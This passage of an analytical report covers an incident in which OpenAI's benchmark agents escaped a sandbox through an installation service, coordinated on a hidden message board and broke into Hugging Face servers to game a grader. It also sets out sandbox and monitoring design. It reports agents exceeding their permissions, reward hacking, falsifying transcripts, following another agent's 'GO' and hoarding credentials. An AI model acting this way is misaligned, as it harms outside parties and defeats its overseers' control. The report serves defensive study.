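| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own network leads staff to start stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The first connection on 8 July came about 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found others unknown to both OpenAI and the service's developer.

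On 9 July, the block on direct connections stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet from its sandbox, but the agent then got out through the installation service. In William James's terms, the agent behaved like Romeo rather than the iron filings. Permission to install software had in effect become permission to use the internet, because the agents could make the service do things they could not do themselves.

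At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems that process datasets, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with the company's public models or datasets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The sandbox had no part in ending the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. An agent with a more destructive task could have done a great deal of damage in that time.

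Refusals also hindered the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the work because it involved large amounts of real attack code. The company switched to an open model on its own computers. The defenders therefore faced a behavioural restriction that OpenAI had reduced for the attacking agents. This is a drawback of relying on refusals, though it supports giving defenders special access more than it supports having no refusals.

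### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents were in contact and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the benchmark's automatic grader worked so that they could get a passing score.

Most of the agents already had the correct answers. According to OpenAI, they had found a shortcut to them but believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They had read about this check in published material on ExploitGym. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. The agents were trying to satisfy the grader they believed they had, as research on reward-seeking would lead one to expect.

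The evidence about motive is good but not conclusive. It comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, where they often wrote plainly that they wanted to fool the grader. The independent investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while testing ways to deceive the grader. Still, both OpenAI's investigation and the independent one found that the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither reported a separate aim.

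### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI describes the incident as cheating for reward, made much worse by impossible tasks, persistence and contact between agents.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. For a single task, the difference is even larger:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

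An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The obvious explanation is that an agent with an honest way to finish has less reason to look for another. Agents stuck on hard tasks also work for longer, which gives them more chances to discover the message board and may explain part of the difference.

A better hacker might solve some of the 198 tasks. But Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If the lower figure is right, about 270 tasks have no intended solution, and models must have found answers to at least 70 of them in some other way. A developer who looked only at the scores would have counted those answers as successes.

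The impossible tasks were more dangerous because OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. Some agents could use far more computing power for reasoning than the company's customers can get. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board.

Training had rewarded this kind of persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that such probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. Some badly designed exercises could be finished only by taking control of a computer, so training rewarded the model for doing so, though nobody had set out to teach it that.

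Contact between agents meant that one agent's discovery could help all the others. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they can't communicate, one agent gets out on average. If they share everything they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

All 1,000 can then use the same route, so on average about 630 get out. A sandbox strong enough for agents working alone may be far too weak for agents that can share their results.

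The effect outlasted individual runs. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator rights. They did not need to share a goal with the earlier agents to do this.

Agents also took instructions from one another. One paused after recognising that it should not harm Hugging Face's systems, because its task covered only the assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and OpenAI thinks they carried the habit over to an unapproved channel. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, which suggests that imitation also played a part.

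Some agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and stayed out, and others objected to particular tactics, such as using a hacked system to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. The agents that joined often did so after writing that the attack was out of scope. This makes it hard to explain the whole incident as a misunderstanding of the rules.

### The effect of different instructions

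After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, a model with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's commercial products did this less than 1 per cent as often as with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses when evaluating research models.

If 700 out of 10,000 agents attacked outside systems at the baseline, fewer than 7 would do so with the production set-up. Kouremetis found a much smaller improvement, with about a quarter of the cheating remaining under the strictest instruction against it. However, OpenAI was testing its own products, and it says only that the rate "can" fall this far. If one of the few remaining agents found a way out and shared it, others might also follow, although they would presumably be less willing to.

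The finding counts against the four-step argument, which relies on permissions and a sandbox and treats behavioural restrictions as unnecessary. A change that included better instructions appears to have greatly reduced how often models attacked the barrier at all. But instructions alone are not enough, since the agents already had one telling them to use only the specified flaw, and hundreds of them worked around it.

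### What follows for the four-step argument

The incident does not test a model without goals, because every agent began with a task goal and OpenAI had trained the main model to pursue such goals persistently. The reports are therefore consistent with the view that a pure predictor would be safe. A base model in the same sandbox would probably not have worked on one problem for days, although nobody has run that comparison.

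But the incident does show that a system can hack and gain power without having power as a final goal. *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, a blog post by ndurner, relays a useful distinction between being "means-misaligned", which the agents were, and "ends-misaligned", which they were not. They used prohibited means to pursue the goal they had been given. This description is fair and mildly reassuring about what the agents wanted, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild its compromised servers.

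The same post quotes the researcher Herbie Bradley, who argues that this was reward hacking and does not imply the more dangerous tendencies that instrumental convergence predicts. The evidence on survival supports him. Wijk and colleagues found that agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. OpenAI's timeline also shows no agent trying to copy a model's weights to another machine, so of the three behaviours, self-replication was missing.

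Bradley's reading is harder to defend when it comes to resources. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, login details and other things that might be useful to the group. They gathered these general-purpose resources before they had a specific use for them. This is a limited form of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and it arose from a goal no more ambitious than passing a test.

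A defender of the argument could reply that OpenAI's sandbox was simply a bad one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* roughly supports this reply. It describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, and the main lessons as old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and giving each program as little access as possible. The reply has considerable merit, because many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared a single set of login details for the installation service until early July, and staff let a run continue after they had seen agents misusing the service. A network with no shared service might well have contained the agents.

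However, the argument is that ordinary precautions are enough, and OpenAI's were better than ordinary. OpenAI knew that it was testing hacking ability, gave the agents a short list of permitted services, and had repaired the most important one days earlier. If a leading AI company can get this wrong, an ordinary business that sets up an agent with a few permissions and a sandbox probably can too. The problem also doesn't seem limited to OpenAI, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

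In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She expects agents with the same motives to be much more capable in six months and to look for whatever holes remain. This is a forecast, and defenders can also use more capable models to find the holes first. OpenAI has since removed the installation service from these sandboxes, which closes that route but doesn't change what the agents were trying to do.

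The fourth premise could still be true of a much stronger barrier. But a barrier against accidents only has to stop an agent that runs into it by mistake, while OpenAI's had to stop hundreds of skilled agents that were searching for a way through and sharing what they found.

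## What permissions and isolation need in order to hold

In the 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and had reason to distrust each other's programs, computer scientists worked out much of what a strong barrier needs. Two of their ideas, least privilege and confinement, apply directly to agents.

### Two ideas from the 1970s

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege: every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. They recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also treated read and write permissions as separate.

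OpenAI's set-up fell short on that last point. Its agents needed to read software packages from the installation service, but the shared login details OpenAI gave them also let them write files there. In May the agents used that permission alone to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw.

The second idea starts from a question Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which was how someone could run a borrowed program on private data and be sure that it passed the data to nobody else. Suppose a company does its accounts with another firm's program. Even if the program can open only the files it needs, it might save a copy of the data where its owner can find it, send a message, or hide a few figures in the bill. It could also signal to another program by changing how heavily it loads the computer.

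Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places that one program can write to and another can read, like the agents' message board. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but can carry more than anyone intended. Covert channels, such as the load on the computer, were never meant to carry information.

One of his conditions is that a confined program must keep no information between uses. A text model seems to meet this condition because running it doesn't change its weights. But OpenAI's agents could read what earlier agents had written, and the research model was still in training, which changes the weights.

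The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. He proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call only programs that are trustworthy or also confined.

### Every service within reach

Under Lampson's weaker rule, "no internet access" has to cover more than the sandbox's own connection. OpenAI also had to confine its installation service unless the service was trustworthy, and OpenAI's trust in it turned out to be misplaced.

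The number of programs that someone has to trust grows quickly. Suppose a sandbox can reach five services, each of those can reach four others, and each of those can reach four more. That makes 5 + 20 + 80 = 105 programs. If an administrator who trusts a program is right 99 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 105 deserve it is:

0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 0.35

Removing one of the five services also removes the 20 programs behind it, which raises the chance to about 43 per cent. This is why removing a service, as OpenAI did with the installation service after the incident, often does more good than repairing it.

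Some leaks can't be closed without slowing the system too much. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 paper by Lipner, who thought storage and legitimate channels were easy to close but that closing covert ones would bring "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". According to the slides, the problem arises because programs share a machine, and the machine's efficiency depends on that sharing.

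Lampson's easier alternative was to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. A channel that carries one bit a second would leak a 20-character password, which is about 160 bits, in under three minutes. A large model's weights might fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and would take about 250,000 years to leak at the same rate. A limit on outgoing data can therefore be a strong defence against self-replication but a weak one against hacking, which may need only the password.

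### Three barriers and one weakness

Since any single barrier may have a hole, security engineers use several. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of another more likely. Suppose an agent has to get past three barriers, and each fails once in 100 runs. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is:

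(1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000

If three barriers fail independently, and all three fail in the same run once in a million runs, a company should expect 0.01 breaches over 10,000 runs. If the barriers also share a weakness that opens all three once in 1,000 runs, the company should expect about 10 breaches, a thousand times as many, although each barrier still looks sound when someone tests it alone.

Adding a fourth barrier that also fails once in 100 runs may or may not help.

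| Barriers | Expected breaches in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.01 |
| Three with a shared weakness | About 10 |
| Four, all with the shared weakness | About 10 |
| Four, the last without the shared weakness | About 0.1 |

Barriers can share a weakness, such as a single set of login details, software they all run on, or an administrator who misconfigures them all in the same way. If a sandbox, a firewall and a monitoring program all run on one cluster of computers, an agent with full control of the cluster might be able to switch off all three. OpenAI's agents gained that level of control over one research cluster in July.

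The figures are invented, and in one respect they understate the risk. They treat failures as random and independent across runs, but a software flaw is always present and causes a breach only if something finds it. An agent that searches harder therefore raises the rate of failure, and if agents in later runs can learn what it found, a second breach becomes much more likely than the first.

### What OpenAI changed

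OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after its July incident. In its technical report, the company calls for several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, including controls to prevent an attack, detect it and limit its effects. It also warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

OpenAI now requires code from high-risk models to run in a sandbox built as a separate virtual computer. Network access is controlled at the sandbox and, independently, at the cluster. High-risk workloads are allowed no direct or indirect internet access, except that particular jobs can use a centrally controlled store of web content. OpenAI also wants to prevent any program, including a supporting service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. This is meant to remove a shared weakness, since network limits give little protection if the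 program they restrict can change them.

OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk workloads can still reach, so that none is easier to escape through than the sandbox itself. This is close to Lampson's 1973 rule.

OpenAI also plans to keep testing, because a secure network can become insecure after several small changes over days or weeks, none of which seems related to security. It is building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly and check that the important limits still hold. When these tests find a hole before an agent does, they reduce the failure rate of every barrier. They help less with flaws that the testing models also miss, and a testing model may well miss the same things as an agent built from a similar model.

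Monitoring is meant to catch what the barriers let through. OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines and bait that should attract only an intruder. It now also requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends watching sequences of actions, because installing a package, looking up a password and contacting an outside address can each look ordinary on its own.

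According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the investigators had used hindsight to improve their monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. The agents also wrote down their plans very openly. Monitoring a model's reasoning is less useful when the model leaves its plans out of that reasoning, as the two stages of o3 sometimes did.

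The last requirement is that someone has the authority to stop a run, and OpenAI did worst on this one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, including the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool worked that day, but nobody stopped the run.

Under the new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas in June somebody would have had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and on clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

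Although half an hour is quick for people, it is fairly slow for agents. In Palisade's experiment, a model needed 30 to 60 minutes to break into a prepared machine and install a working copy, so an agent could finish one copy while staff were still deciding. False alarms are also a problem for the rule. If monitors check a million transcripts a day and wrongly raise a severe alert on 1 in 100,000, staff will get ten false alerts daily, and each one could halt an experiment. Staff may then start to dismiss alerts, much as Claude Code's users came to approve almost everything.

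These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its defences, and several of the measures were still under development when it published them in August 2026.

### Official guidance

Governments had begun to give similar advice before the incident. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on agents built on text models, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The risks listed in the announcement include privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than anyone meant it to have. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically about such systems.

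Its central instruction, as quoted by TinyFish, an AI company, is to assume, until testing methods mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly. Organisations should therefore put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The advice sensibly doesn't depend on whether a model has goals, which is hard to establish.

Only some of the harms an agent might cause can be reversed. If an agent deletes another team's file, the team can restore it from a backup. But if it copies private code from another company, nobody can make the code private again, and a model's weights are equally hard to get back once they are on a stranger's computer. An organisation that relies on recovery still needs strong barriers against the harms it can't undo.

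More detailed American standards may follow. In January 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, asked for information on how to secure agents against hijacking and other attacks. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies, which include calls for least privilege combined with isolation. Several companies also wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with limited permissions that administrators can revoke at machine speed. With separate identities, staff can cut off one misbehaving agent while the rest keep working. OpenAI's agents shared login details, which would have made it harder to tell them apart or shut out just one.

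### Answers that people act on

Lampson wanted to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller, the person it works for. Even a perfect solution would leave the channel to the caller open. A company that confines a text model still reads its output, because otherwise there would be no reason to run it. That output could persuade an employee to hand over a password or install a program without any barrier failing.

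Lampson considered that a borrowed program might do its job badly. He saw no general technical solution, but thought the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence. That is reasonable for an accounting program, whose sums someone can check, but much less reassuring when the output is a persuasive argument.

The best evidence on how persuasive such arguments can be comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people discussed a political issue or a charity by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could earn cash prizes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers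 did. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

The effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

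The AI seems to have won largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and came almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting how much a model may write therefore weakens this channel, much as Lampson's limit weakens a covert one, but doesn't close it, because the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a trained champion.

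People were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This undermines Lampson's hope that bad outputs would serve as evidence, at least in conversations of about 15 minutes.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. This is an important limit in politics, where an election may be months away, but it matters less for a request for access, because an employee needs to stay persuaded only long enough to type a password.

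A larger doubt is whether persuasive conversations happen when nobody pays people to have them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue quietly against their users' views of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no change. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

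The quiet method had few openings. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen basic income mentioned at all. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share still reached only 60 per cent. On their main scale, which combined three questions, the quiet effect was 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If all of it came from the 60 per cent, the effect on them was:

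0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057

The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The quiet arguments were also brief, since the chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. That seems right for politics, but it is less reassuring for a company that runs agents. An employee working with an agent on the payroll system will routinely discuss payroll access with it, which gives the agent a chance to persuade them. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar quiet instructions to favour it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect on basic income, and part of it remained three weeks later.

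In both studies, the researchers told the AI to persuade, so the results measure how well it can persuade people but not whether it would try to without being told. The capability alone may be enough to cause harm, because a model with no final goal will still write a convincing case for whatever its user requests, and the reader may be someone other than the user.

### What each kind of restriction covers

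Developers have tried to limit persuasion mainly through a model's training and instructions, since a sandbox can't recognise a lie. This is one of the places where only a behavioural restriction works, because it can apply to every answer, including those that go to people outside the company. A behavioural restriction also still applies when a technical barrier has a hole in it. For example, no barrier stopped the OpenAI agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

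A technical restriction also covers a model that is willing to take a forbidden action. If an agent has no password for the payroll database, it doesn't matter whether it tries to get the records because of a stranger's hidden instructions, a careless prompt or a goal left over from training. The administrator doesn't need to understand the model, which is a great advantage while nobody can say with confidence what a model's goals are. But the restriction applies only where somebody has set it up. When a criminal runs an open model that doesn't refuse requests, the only remaining limits are the defenses of the computers under attack.

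Some safeguards fall between the two. OpenAI offers customers an automatic reviewer, a second model that examines an agent's riskier actions and can block them. Bengio has proposed using his Scientist AI as a similar check on other systems. These checks are technical because they sit outside the agent and can stop an action whatever the agent outputs, but they still depend on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. OpenAI found that its reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt it tested from the July incident. That is useful protection, but some dangerous actions would still have got through.

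Both kinds of restriction make a model less useful, though in different ways. Refusals block honest users as well as attackers because, as the Cloud Security Alliance explains, a filter for malicious content can't distinguish someone building an attack from someone studying one to stop it. Refusals also interfere with testing, so in July OpenAI had fewer restrictions on its models while it was asking them to hack.

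Isolation makes work slower and less convenient. An agent with no internet access can't look up documentation or install a missing package, so staff have to supply what it needs in advance. Some readers of Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* thought the company should have physically disconnected the network from the outside. That would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would have slowed work that needs outside software or data. Even the changes OpenAI did make disrupted its work. It paused some training on models it meant to release, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

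Isolation can also give an agent a reason to break out. In the spreadsheet task of May, the barrier made the task impossible, which gave the agent a reason to attack it. An administrator who withdraws a permission should therefore check that the job is still possible without it, or make sure the agent will stop and say that it isn't. OpenAI is now training its models to do this, using graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The sandbox then faces fewer attacks, but only because of a restriction inside the model.

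### Whether control is worth attempting

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks much of this effort is going in the wrong direction. His August 2026 essay compares AI agents to genies that grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. He argues that a company can add a rule against stealing the test answers, but human language always leaves goals underspecified, so a clever enough agent will find something the rule doesn't cover. Kouremetis's experiments give this some support, since agents told not to cheat changed how they cheated.

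His main argument is that the capability has spread widely. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free and open model that he considers a rival to the leading American ones. He also reports that a Czech company, Aisle, reproduced the vulnerability findings of Anthropic's Mythos using a smaller, cheaper model with better surrounding software. He estimates that any American lead is only a few months. He therefore considers many measures futile, including export controls, limits on who may use a model, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research.

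Schneier wants the best AI working on defence instead, and he points to the refusals that hampered Hugging Face's defenders. They turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes how odd it is for an American company to rely on a Chinese model after an attack by an American one. Schneier asks the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced hacking skills, so that defenders can use them.

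His concern about misuse is well founded. Nothing OpenAI does to its own network will restrain a stranger with an open model, and refusals in commercial products give only partial protection when a comparable model without them is free to download. He overstates when he writes that open models can't have guardrails, since Qwen's open models refused many of Palisade's requests to hack and replicate. But the determined people he worries about can remove those refusals.

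His argument is much weaker against a company's controls on its own agents. Most of the measures on his list are meant to keep a capability away from other people. Permissions, isolation and a rule for stopping runs are meant to contain a program on the owner's computers, where the owner decides what runs. The existence of Kimi K3 doesn't make it harder for OpenAI to shut down an evaluation. If the on-call staff had stopped the run in June, the agents would have lost a week of access to the installation service.

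OpenAI agrees with much of Schneier's forecast. It expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon and attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and it also recommends using more AI in defence. But they disagree about slowing down. OpenAI says it will pace the development of new capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up, while Schneier considers pauses futile because development will continue elsewhere. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model that had broken into Hugging Face, though this did not affect other developers' models.
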